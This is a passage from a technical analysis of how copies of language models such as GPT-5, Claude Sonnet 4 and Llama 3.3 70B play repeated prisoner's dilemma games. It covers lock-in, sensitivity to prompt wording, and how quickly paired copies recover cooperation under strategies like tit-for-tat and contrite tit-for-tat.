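The figures also limit how many games can lie between the two extremes. For a game with distance *d*, the product *d*(2 − *d*) is 0 at either extreme and 1 in the middle. Its average over all the games equals *m*(2 − *m*) minus the variance. For Qwen2.5-32B with private reasoning, this average is less than 0.2, so the products for the ten games add up to less than 2. The product is at least 0.75 for any game with a distance between 0.5 and 1.5, so at most two games can lie in this range. The other eight or more consisted mostly of cooperation or mostly of defection. If these games did lock in, the outcome was due to chance, because the model and the prompt were the same each time.

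Llama-3-70B with private reasoning has a similar mean but a much smaller spread. By the same calculation, at least five of its ten games ended between 0.25 and 1.75, well away from constant play. These games could still have locked in, since 23 rounds of mutual cooperation followed by 27 of mutual defection would give a distance of 0.92. A distance near 0 or 2 also doesn't show when the few exceptional moves occurred. Confirming whether a game locked in would require its round-by-round moves.

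### Renaming the moves

The main counterexample to a general tendency to lock in comes from a test of prompt wording. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos first removed the statement about the equilibrium, then presented the game as a neutral task without its name. They later doubled each payoff and added 1, which leaves the incentives unchanged, and finally replaced the words Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. All the models gave one-word answers.

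The table shows how often one of the two copies, Player A, cooperated. For the altered prompts, each figure is an average over three to five games at a temperature of 0.7.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium statement removed | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
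| Neutral task, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models cooperated in nearly every round except when the wording changed, which led to mixed play. Llama-3-8B was also sensitive to the other changes. It defected in almost every round when the prompt named the game, but cooperated in every round of the neutral task with rescaled payoffs.

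If every game with Circle and Square had locked into one outcome or the other, the standard deviations would have been about 45 to 50 percentage points. They were 13 points for Llama-3-70B, 21 for Qwen2.5-72B, 29 for Qwen2.5-32B and 32 for Llama-3-8B. These estimates are rough because there were so few games, but they suggest that all four models mixed their moves within games.

At temperature zero, Player A chose the cooperative shape in all 50 rounds with both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B. Results can be very different at a higher temperature because a model at temperature zero always picks its more probable move, whether that move has a probability of 51% or 99%. The same choice in every round at temperature zero is therefore weak evidence that the model strongly prefers one outcome.

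Measurements inside Llama-3-8B also suggest that the wording affects its choice. A language model computes its answer in successive layers, and a method called the logit lens translates each layer's state into probabilities for the next word. With the original words, the probability of Cooperate rose to 0.95 near the end of the computation, then fell to 0.39 in the last layer. The late rise disappeared when Circle and Square replaced the original words.

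The model's final answer mostly followed the history. When the history repeated one shape, the model chose that shape with probability 0.85 to 0.93. If two copies each repeated their shared move at that rate, they would keep matching for only about four to seven rounds on average, which is too short for lock-in. This estimate is rough because the measurements used a slightly different prompt format from the games.

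### Dilemmas with random payoffs

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated six other social dilemmas with random payoffs and the same neutral shapes. Player A's cooperation rate ranged from 0% to 39% for the three larger models. They report that no model locked into cooperation at a temperature of 0.7, although Llama-3-8B came close in one game, with 95% cooperation and a distance of 1.92.

In another of these games, copies of Llama-3-8B settled into lasting exploitation. Player A almost never cooperated, and the mean distance of 0.98 implies that Player B cooperated in about two thirds of the rounds. Copies with a symmetric history can't settle into this pattern, but here the payoffs differed between the two players, so the copies had unequal prompts from the start.

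### Neutral labels with other models

Copies sometimes settle on cooperation rather than mixed play even when the actions have neutral labels. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) called cooperation Blue and defection Yellow. For each of five small models, they had copies play one 100-round game against each other, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Copies of Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, and copies of Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B did so in most rounds.

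However, the prompt listed Blue first, so a model that tended to choose the first option would also appear cooperative. Qwen 2.5 7B also chose Blue in every round of a second experiment, where the prompt said that its opponent kept changing. It may therefore have chosen Blue because it favored that label or the first position in the list.

Phi Mini MoE behaved differently, cooperating in 28% of rounds. If its two copies had always made the same move, each would have earned 156 points at that rate. Gao and Raffo report 177 points, so the copies must have made different moves in some rounds. Its cooperation also varied more over the game than the other models' did. Each model played only one game, so we can't tell whether another game would have gone the same way.

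Affonso randomised the neutral labels and tested newer models. His round-by-round figures combine games against copies, other models and fixed strategies, so they can't show how long copies keep making the same move. The opening round is more informative because the model has no record of its opponent yet. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 opened with cooperation in 99% to 100% of games, so two copies would almost always start by cooperating. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, so its copies would almost always start by defecting. Gemini 3 Pro's opening cooperation rate of 86.9% implies that its copies would make different first moves in about 23% of games.

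These models therefore had strong preferences without the words Cooperate and Defect. The mixed play with Circle and Square may be specific to the older models or to that prompt.

### Copies that converge during a game

Copies may also start with different moves and become more alike. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, observed this when three copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large) played a ten-round public goods game. Each round, a player can keep 10 points or contribute them to a pot, which the experimenters multiply and divide equally among the players. At the highest multiplier, 2.9, contributing 10 points returns only 9.67 to the contributor, but everyone gains if all contribute.

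The copies' choices differed less often in later rounds, and the differences almost disappeared for Mistral Large. The copies converged mainly on keeping their points, and they converged faster when the prompt gave them selfish personalities. With cooperative personalities, some copies continued to contribute while others didn't.

Copies can converge this way without responding to each other, because even independent players match more often as their probability of contributing approaches zero. The prompt also announced the last round, which gave every copy a reason to stop contributing near the end.

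### A persona written as a list

Small changes to a prompt can also change which outcome newer models reach. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at a temperature of 0.3. The copies played 30 games of ten rounds in each condition, with the usual payoffs and the moves named Cooperate and Defect.

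Each prompt began with a persona, a short description of the character the model should adopt. It described a strategic participant who maximises long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's behaviour and stays competitive. Ye and colleagues wrote the persona as ordinary prose, a bulleted list or a table.

Copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the prose version and in 23.0% with the list. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 62.0 to 88.3 percentage points. The list also changed the wording slightly, turning "while staying competitive" into a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive". But the table contained that instruction too, and copies given the table still cooperated in 97.0% of moves.

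The payoffs show what replaced the lost cooperation. In a single round, the two copies together earn 6 points from mutual cooperation, 5 from a split and 2 from mutual defection. Their combined total over the 300 rounds of a condition is therefore

600 + 2 × (number of cooperative moves) + (number of split rounds).

With the list, the copies made the same move in at least 91% of rounds, while two unrelated players who each cooperated 23% of the time would match in only about 65%. The 91% figure is inferred from the move counts and scores. Changing from prose to the list removed 451 cooperative moves and about 887 points. Losing those moves would by itself have lowered the total by 902 points, so the list games must have had about 15 more split rounds, in which one copy cooperated and the other defected. The prose games had only 11 defections and therefore at most 11 split rounds, so the list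 games had at most about 26.

With the list, about 220 of the 300 rounds were mutual defection and nearly 60 were mutual cooperation. Judging from the confidence interval, the cooperation rate had a standard deviation of roughly 35 percentage points across games. It would have been about 42, the maximum, if every game had been all cooperation or all defection. Most pairs of GPT-5.2 copies therefore seem to have settled into defection, while a minority kept cooperating. Because the games had only ten rounds, they can't show how much longer either pattern would have lasted.

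The description of the rules also mattered. With the prose persona, describing the moves as cooperating "fairly" or exploiting the other player increased cooperation between GPT-5.2 copies by 19.3 points over the standard description. So the standard description can have produced at most 80.7% cooperation, although the same persona had produced 98.2% with slightly different instructions. Changing how the prompt presented the history changed cooperation by at most 6.2 points.

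### How feedback can enlarge a small change

A small change in how often a model opens with cooperation can have a large effect on the whole game. Suppose one prompt makes a model always open with cooperation, and another makes it do so 90% of the time. Under both prompts, the model then follows grim trigger, so any defection leads to permanent defection.

With the second prompt, both copies open with cooperation in 0.9² = 81% of games and then cooperate until the end. In the other 19%, both defect from round 2 onwards. Average cooperation over ten rounds is

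(0.9 + 9 × 0.81)/10 = 0.819.

A change of 10 percentage points in the opening move reduced overall cooperation by 18 points. This is because either copy can make the damaging move, which nearly doubles the risk, and the history then extends the damage to the remaining nine rounds.

Fixed opponents weaken this feedback. Against a player who always defects, a model using grim trigger defects from round 2 on, whatever its opening move, so its average cooperation changes by only 1 point. Against a player who always cooperates, the change is 10 points, because only the model can start the defection.

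The effect between copies can be smaller under a different policy. For example, two copies that play win-stay lose-shift reach mutual cooperation by round 3 at the latest. The table compares the effects of the same 10-point change in the opening move. The fixed opponents are tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates, one who always defects and one who chooses at random.

| Policy after the opening | Change between copies | Average change against the fixed opponents |
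|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 18 points | 6 points |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 points | 4.5 points |

### Copies compared with fixed opponents

Ye and colleagues used the same four kinds of fixed opponent to measure how interaction between copies alters the effect of a persona's format. For each model, they averaged the size of the format's effect on cooperation across the four opponents and compared that average with the effect when copies played each other. The figures below are in percentage points of cooperation.

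| Model | Prose to list, fixed opponents | Prose to list, copies | Prose to table, fixed opponents | Prose to table, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Changing from prose to the list had a larger effect between copies for three of the models and a smaller one for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing from prose to the table had a larger effect between copies only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a much smaller one for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The small difference for DeepSeek V3.2 was within the margin of error. Playing against a copy therefore doesn't always amplify the effect of a change in the prompt, even for the same model.

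Feedback alone can't explain GPT-5.2's results with the table. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier paper by the same team (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports how GPT-5.2 played against an opponent who always cooperates. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with prose. Against this opponent, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in essentially every round with prose and defected in essentially every round with the table, including the first.

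Yet copies of GPT-5.2 given the same table cooperated in 97% of moves. Even if all their defections came in the first round, at least 70% of their opening moves were cooperative. The difference was therefore present before the copies had any history to respond to.

The wording of the prompts is a likely explanation. Prompts for games between copies described the opponent as "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing", while prompts for the other games described it as following a fixed policy. Comparing the two kinds of game therefore mixes the effect of feedback with the effect of the description. The description may also account for part of the 75-point change with the list. Using the same description in both kinds of game would separate the two effects.

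## What follows a single defection between two copies?

A cooperative run usually ends with one copy defecting alone. Suppose two copies cooperate until an error in round 0 turns copy 2's move into a defection. Copy 1's latest outcome is now CD and copy 2's is DC. If the policy is based only on the last round, what happens next depends on its probabilities of cooperating after CD, DC and DD.

### Eight strategies after one defection

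There are eight deterministic memory-one strategies that cooperate after mutual cooperation, because a strategy can prescribe either move after each of the other three outcomes. The table shows what two copies of each strategy do after copy 1 cooperates and copy 2 defects in round 0, written C/D.

| Response to CD, DC, DD | Name | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
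| C, C, C | Always cooperate | C/C | C/C | C/C | 1 round |
| C, C, D | None | C/C | C/C | C/C | 1 round |
| D, D, C | Win-stay lose-shift | D/D | C/C | C/C | 2 rounds |
| D, D, D | Grim trigger | D/D | D/D | D/D | Never |
| D, C, D | Tit-for-tat | D/C | C/D | D/C | Never |
| D, C, C | Forgiver | D/C | C/D | D/C | Never |
| C, D, C | None | C/D | C/D | C/D | Never |
| C, D, D | None | C/D | C/D | C/D | Never |

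The first four strategies respond to CD and DC with the same move, so the copies match again in round 1. The other four respond with different moves, so the copies stay split until another error occurs.

When both copies play tit-for-tat, a single defection makes them take turns defecting. In round 1, copy 1 retaliates for copy 2's defection while copy 2 cooperates. Copy 1's latest outcome is now DC (it defected and the other copy cooperated), which was copy 2's latest outcome one round earlier. Because the copies share a policy, copy 1 cooperates next, as copy 2 did in round 1. Copy 2 now has the outcome that copy 1 had, so it retaliates. The copies keep swapping outcomes and moves each round.

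Forgiver produces the same sequence. It can cooperate after mutual defection, but the copies never defect together. With the last two strategies, copy 2 keeps defecting while copy 1 keeps cooperating, so they never swap roles.

Forgiver recovers when the players take turns, as in the game Zagorsky and colleagues studied. After copy 2 defects by mistake, copy 1 retaliates. Both players' latest moves are then defections, so copy 2 cooperates, and copy 1 cooperates in turn. When the players move simultaneously, copy 2 returns to cooperation in the same round that copy 1 retaliates, so one copy is again cooperating while the other defects.

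Zagorsky and colleagues calculated payoffs for turn-taking with errors. Two Forgivers earn 174.8 points each, close to the 190.0 each for two unconditional cooperators. Two tit-for-tat players earn 104.5 each, and two win-stay lose-shift players earn 106.5 each. Changing the order of moves therefore reverses the results for Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift.

### GPT-4 and the opponent who defected once

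In an early experiment, GPT-4 behaved much like a grim trigger player. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had it play ten rounds, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection.

Changing the order of the options, their labels or the unit of payment didn't make GPT-4 more forgiving. When the prompt explained that the opponent would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 returned to cooperation in round 3.

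GPT-4 scored higher by refusing to forgive this program. It earned nothing in the first round and 10 points in each of the other nine, for a total of 90, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned 72. But a copy of GPT-4 probably would have retaliated, which the program never did. Two copies that follow grim trigger earn only 5 points each per round after a defection.

Akata and colleagues also had GPT-4 play a copy of itself. Both cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points each, so neither copy had a defection to respond to.

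### Recovery times for five newer models

Pal and colleagues collected 50 answers for each outcome of the previous round, and recovery times for five newer models can be calculated from them. All five cooperated every time after mutual cooperation. The table shows how often they cooperated after the other outcomes and how long two copies would take to recover on average.

| Model | After CD | After DC | After DD | Expected recovery |
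|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 9.5 rounds |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | Never |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 3.2 rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 3.9 rounds |

The last column comes from applying the three-state chain to these answers. When Pal and colleagues had copies play full games, no copy defected before the last round, so they observed no recoveries.

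When one copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperates and the other defects, the copy that cooperated always defects in the next round, and the copy that defected cooperates with probability 0.02. The two copies therefore choose differently again with probability 0.02 and both defect with probability 0.98.

After mutual defection, each copy cooperates with probability 0.42. Both cooperate with probability 0.42² = 0.1764, exactly one cooperates with probability 2 × 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.4872, and both defect with probability 0.58² = 0.3364.

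Let *S* be the expected number of rounds until mutual cooperation starting from a split, and *M* the expected number starting from mutual defection. In both cases one round passes, and the copies may then need more time:

*S* = 1 + 0.02*S* + 0.98*M*

*M* = 1 + 0.4872*S* + 0.3364*M*

The first equation gives *S* = *M* + 1.0204. Substituting this into the second gives 0.1764*M* = 1.4971, so *M* is about 8.5 and *S* about 9.5.

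Recovery times vary widely around the average. The same chain gives about a one in three chance that the copies still haven't recovered after ten rounds.

A calculation by Pal and colleagues provides a check on the chain above. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes opens with defection, so some games between its copies start with one cooperating and the other defecting. The calculation gives each copy 2.96 points per round in games lasting 100 rounds on average. The chain gives the same figure when the opening probability of cooperation is 0.82.

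### Fast recovery and cheap recovery

Compared with mutual cooperation, the pair loses 1 point in a split round and 4 in a round of mutual defection. The following averages include the points lost in round 0.

| Model | Split rounds | Rounds of mutual defection | Points lost by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 5.7 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.8 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

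GPT-5's copies recover sooner than Llama 3.3 70B's but lose more points, because they always defect together before recovering. The difference in points lost is larger between the two models whose copies never recover. Claude Sonnet 4's copies lose 1 point per round by taking turns exploiting each other, while GPT-4o's lose 4 by defecting together.

GPT-5's answers fall between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver, as Pal and colleagues point out. The two strategies differ only in what they do after DC. For any mixture of them, let *c* be the probability of cooperating after DC. The exploited copy always retaliates, so the pair can recover only if the other copy defects again. This leads to mutual defection, after which both cooperate. The expected recovery time is

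1 + 1/(1 − *c*).

After a single defection, the more readily the defector returns to cooperation (measured by *c*), the longer the two copies take to recover. Recovery takes 2 rounds for win-stay lose-shift (*c* = 0), 3.2 rounds for GPT-5 (*c* = 0.54), and 11 rounds at *c* = 0.9. Two copies of Forgiver (*c* = 1) never recover.

### How firm is "never"?

In the chain, two of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, never recover, but this conclusion is much less secure for Claude Sonnet 4. If each copy departed from its usual response 1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4's copies would recover in about 50 rounds on average, because one unexpected move by either copy would end the alternation. GPT-4o's copies would need about 10,000 rounds, because both would have to cooperate unexpectedly in the same round.

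Fifty answers are too few to rule out such small probabilities, since the 95% intervals that Pal and colleagues report allow departures of up to about 7%. If the models departed 7% of the time after every outcome except mutual cooperation, Claude Sonnet 4's copies would recover in about 9 rounds and GPT-4o's in about 200.

The finite recovery times are also uncertain. The table below shows how each model's recovery time changes as the probability that affects it most moves from one end of its 95% interval to the other, while the other probabilities stay fixed.

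| Model | Probability varied | Range | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | After DD | 0.29 to 0.56 | 18 to 6 rounds |
| GPT-5 | After DC | 0.40 to 0.67 | 2.7 to 4.0 rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | After CD | 0.16 to 0.40 | 6.3 to 2.6 rounds |

The data therefore don't establish whether GPT-5 or Llama 3.3 70B recovers faster.

A model can also sustain cooperation in theory without being able to restore it. Pal and colleagues call a strategy a "partner" if it always cooperates with a copy of itself and no opponent can gain by using a different strategy against it. In infinitely long games, all five models' strategies qualify, including GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4's. The definition concerns games without errors, so two partners may still be unable to return to cooperation after an error.

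### Prompts that change the recovery time

Pal and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt and repeated their questions. Applying the chain to some of the new answers gives the following recovery times, in rounds.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 9.5 | Never | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| "Play like a pro." | 2.1 | 16 | 85 | 2.7 | Never |
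| "Think about fair outcomes." | Never | 1.0 | 17 | 50 | 51 |
| "Be a saint." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 51 |

The longest finite times are very rough, because some depend on a single answer out of 50. Still, the table shows that more cooperative instructions can slow recovery. When GPT-5 was asked to think about fair outcomes, its cooperation rate did not fall after any outcome, yet its expected recovery time rose from 3.2 to 50 rounds. It always cooperated after exploiting the other player, but still retaliated 49 times out of 50 after being exploited. These answers are close to Forgiver's, so two copies of GPT-5 would keep swapping the roles of exploiter and exploited.

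"Be a saint" solved the problem for four models by removing retaliation altogether. Llama 3.3 70B still retaliated every time.

The stated length of the game also matters. In another experiment, the prompt gave a 1% chance that the interaction would end after each round. Llama 3.3 70B then followed grim trigger in all its answers, so its copies would never recover. GPT-5 cooperated more often after exploiting the other player (43 times out of 50), which lengthens its expected recovery to about 8 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4's answers didn't change.

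Payoffs can have an even larger effect. With payoffs of 11, 10, 1 and 0, GPT-4o cooperated 47 times out of 50 after mutual defection, and its copies would recover in 2.3 rounds. With payoffs of 12, 10, 2 and 0, it cooperated only 5 times, so recovery would take about 120 rounds. A recovery time therefore describes a model under a particular prompt and may be very different in another game.

### What changes when the prompt includes two rounds

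The prompts above contained only the last round. Pal and colleagues also asked for decisions after each combination of the last two rounds, again 50 times each. The next table compares the recovery times calculated from the two sets of answers, assuming that the copies had cooperated in the round before the defection.

| Model | Prompt includes one round | Prompt includes two rounds |
|---|---|---|
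| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 rounds | Never |
| GPT-4o | Never | Never |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 rounds | 5.7 rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 rounds | 1.2 rounds |

Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the most. After mutual defection, it cooperated in 21 of 50 answers when the prompt showed only that round, and in none of 50 when the prompt also showed that the round before had been a split or mutual defection. After the first defection, its copies would both defect and keep defecting.

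Claude Sonnet 4's copies still fail to recover, but in a different pattern. Both defect in round 1. In round 2, the copy that made the original defection cooperates and the other exploits it. Both defect again in round 3, and in round 4 they swap the roles they had in round 2. This cycle then repeats, so each copy cooperates in only one round out of four.

Llama 3.3 70B recovers faster because it often doesn't retaliate. When the other player defects after a round of mutual cooperation, Llama still cooperates in the next round 38 times out of 50. In the remaining cases, one copy cooperates and the other defects for one more round, and then both cooperate.

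Copies that see the whole game have even more information, and neither set of answers shows how they would use it. Models newer than these five may also respond differently.

### Why tit-for-tat falls to 50% cooperation

After a single error, two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating against each other unless further errors end the exchange. If each copy plays the opposite of its intended move with a small probability *e*, rounds in which both err are rare enough to ignore.

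During mutual cooperation, an error by either copy causes a split, with probability 2*e* per round. During a split, one copy intends to cooperate and the other to defect. If the copy that intends to defect cooperates by mistake, they return to mutual cooperation. If the copy that intends to cooperate defects by mistake, they move to mutual defection. Each of these errors has probability *e* per round. Mutual defection, like mutual cooperation, ends when either copy makes an error, with probability 2*e* per round.

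In the long run, the copies must enter mutual cooperation as often as they leave it. If *p* is the share of rounds with mutual cooperation and *s* the share with a split, then 2*ep* = *es*, so *s* = 2*p*. The same argument applies to mutual defection. The copies therefore cooperate together in a quarter of rounds, split in half and defect together in a quarter. Each cooperates half the time:

1/4 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

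Average cooperation is 50% regardless of the error rate, because making errors ten times rarer makes every phase last ten times longer. Each copy's average payoff also stays the same, at (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, as Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund calculated in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (1997).

*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* gives, for every deterministic memory-one strategy, the cooperation rate that two copies approach as errors become very rare.

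| Strategy | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% |
| Cooperate except after mutual defection | 100% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 100% |
| Forgiver | 75% |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% |
| Grim trigger | 0% |

Forgiver does better than tit-for-tat because a second error always restores cooperation between its copies, either immediately or after one round of mutual defection. The copies therefore spend half their time cooperating and half taking turns exploiting each other.

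Grim trigger does worst because one error ends mutual cooperation, but restoring it takes two simultaneous errors. As errors become rarer, periods of cooperation get longer, but periods of mutual defection lengthen much faster.

The order of these limits matters for real games. In a ten-round game with an error rate of one in a million, two grim-trigger copies would almost certainly cooperate throughout. Long-run rates describe short games only when errors are likely to occur in them.

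### Generosity

Game theorists have proposed several remedies for this weakness of tit-for-tat. The simplest is generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection with probability *q*. After a round in which only one copy defects, that copy cooperates, and the exploited copy cooperates with probability *q*. The pair therefore returns to mutual cooperation in 1/*q* rounds on average.

A larger *q* speeds up recovery but also makes the strategy easier to exploit. Suppose an opponent defects once against a generous player and then returns to cooperation. The opponent gains 2 points in the first round, earning 5 instead of 3. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, which costs the opponent 3 points. In a long game, the defection doesn't pay if

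3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, so *q* ≤ 1/3.

An opponent who always defects earns 5 points with probability *q* and 1 point otherwise, or 1 + 4*q* on average. This is no more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation if *q* is at most 1/2. The first limit is stricter, so the highest safe value is 1/3. With general payoffs *T* for exploiting, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for being exploited, the formula is

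*q* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}.

Boerlijst and colleagues use the same value of 1/3 for these payoffs. At that rate, two copies recover in 3 rounds on average.

Llama 3.3 70B's one-round answers resemble this strategy. After a round in which only its opponent defected, it cooperated slightly less often than the limit of one third. It cooperated more often after mutual defection, but an opponent that always defected would still earn only about 2.7 points per round against it, less than from mutual cooperation.

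*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that two memory-one strategies always return to mutual cooperation after an error if both meet three conditions. Each must maintain mutual cooperation, never let an opponent average more than the payoff for mutual cooperation, and have some chance of cooperating after every defection by the other player. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger don't guarantee this recovery.

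According to the paper, a defection may also be a ploy instead of an error, as it was when the Gemma 3 12B copy probed its opponent. A player using generous tit-for-tat doesn't need to know the reason for a defection, because the strategy limits forgiveness enough that neither errors nor deliberate tests are profitable.

### Contrition

Two tit-for-tat copies fail to recover from a single defection because the original defector retaliates against the other's retaliation. Contrite tit-for-tat avoids this by tracking each player's standing. A player who cooperates is in good standing. A player who defects falls into bad standing, unless it was in good standing and the other player was not. The strategy defects when it is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing, and otherwise cooperates.

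| Round | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates, good standing | Defects by mistake, bad standing |
| 1 | Retaliates, keeps good standing | Cooperates, regains good standing |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The pair recovers in two rounds. Each copy earns 5 points over rounds 0 and 1, so the copy that made the error gains no advantage over the other.

A rule that depends only on the last round's moves can't distinguish retaliation from unprovoked defection. After copy 1 defects and copy 2 cooperates in round 1, for example, a player who sees only those moves can't tell whether copy 1 was retaliating. The full history settles this, and both copies can use it to calculate the same standings.

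Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrition fails if a player misperceives a move. If one player wrongly believes the other has defected, the two can start taking turns defecting, as under tit-for-tat. In the experiments with language models, however, a program writes the correct moves into both prompts, so this kind of disagreement can arise only if the model misreads its record or works out the standings incorrectly.

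The table below shows how closely each model's answers to the two-round prompts match contrite tit-for-tat. The second column gives the moves that strategy prescribes, and the other columns give how often each model cooperated.

| Last two rounds | Contrite move | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC, then DC | C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 100% |
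| CC, then CD | D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| DC, then CD | C | 0% | 4% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| CD, then DC | C | 100% | 6% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-5 comes closest in one important respect, because it tended to accept retaliation. It always retaliated when the other player defected after mutual cooperation, but usually cooperated when the other player's defection followed its own. After retaliating, though, it returned to cooperation only half the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the three uncertain steps gives a 29% chance that its copies would complete the contrite sequence and recover in round 2.

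Claude Sonnet 4 does the reverse. It returns to cooperation after retaliating, but doesn't accept retaliation for its own defection. Llama 3.3 70B follows every cooperative part of the rule but usually doesn't retaliate.

A related remedy also requires more than one round of memory. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes that a player normally use tit-for-tat but, after making an error, temporarily do the opposite of the other player's last move. With two copies, the mistaken player defects again in round 1 while the other retaliates. In round 2, the mistaken player cooperates and the other retaliates once more. Both cooperate in round 3. The mistaken player returns to ordinary tit-for-tat once mutual cooperation resumes, or if the other player exploits it twice in a row.

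### Win-stay lose-shift and the cost of each remedy

Win-stay lose-shift restores cooperation without a record of who defected first. The exploited copy earns nothing in round 0, so it switches to defection, while the other earns 5 points and keeps defecting. In round 1 both defect and earn 1 point each. Because their moves and payoffs now match, both switch back to cooperation at the same time.

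Win-stay lose-shift also recovers from misperceived moves, as Boerlijst and colleagues show, because a disagreement about the last round soon leads both players to the same outcome again. But its stability depends on the payoffs. An opponent who defects once against it, and then follows the same strategy, earns 5 points and then 1, which is the same total of 6 as cooperating in both rounds. If the game might end after the first round, defecting is slightly better on average.

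The usual payoffs therefore lie exactly on the boundary. If *w* is the probability of another round, Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition for stability as

*T* + *wP* < *R* + *wR*.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition for stability becomes 5 + *w* < 3 + 3*w*, which no probability *w* satisfies. A smaller temptation to defect makes the strategy stable in sufficiently long games. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds it stable in simultaneous games when the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost and errors are rare.

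The remedies also differ in how much a single error reduces the pair's total payoff. This table gives the reduction relative to uninterrupted cooperation, assuming no further errors.

| Strategy used by both copies | Recovery | Points lost by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 round | 1 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 rounds | 2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, *q* = 1/3 | 3 rounds on average | 3 on average |
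| Win-stay lose-shift | 2 rounds | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat with temporary reversal | 3 rounds | 6 |

Unconditional cooperation loses the fewest points after an error, but it gives the other player no reason to avoid deliberate defection. Among the strategies that retaliate, contrite tit-for-tat loses the fewest because the copies never defect in the same round.

The best remedy also depends on the opponent. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who hadn't adapted to errors, while contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even more effectively with players who had. Two copies with the same remedy have both adapted to errors, which favours contrition if the model can reliably track who defected first.

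## How can two copies leave mutual defection?

After a round of mutual defection, both copies have the same latest outcome, DD. They can return to cooperation if both cooperate in the same round, or if one cooperates alone and the other then joins it.

If each copy independently cooperates with probability *d* after mutual defection, both cooperate with probability *d*² and only one does with probability 2*d*(1 − *d*). A lone return to cooperation is more likely than a joint one when *d* is below 2/3, and the ratio grows as *d* falls. At *d* = 0.05, a lone return is 38 times as likely as a joint one.

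The two copies restore mutual cooperation immediately if both return to cooperating in the same round. If only one does, the other still defects in that round, and the outcome then depends on what both copies do next.

| The lone cooperator's next move | The other copy's next move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates again | Cooperates | Mutual cooperation |
| Retaliates | Cooperates | Another split, with the roles reversed |
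| Cooperates again | Keeps defecting | The same split again |
| Retaliates | Keeps defecting | Mutual defection |

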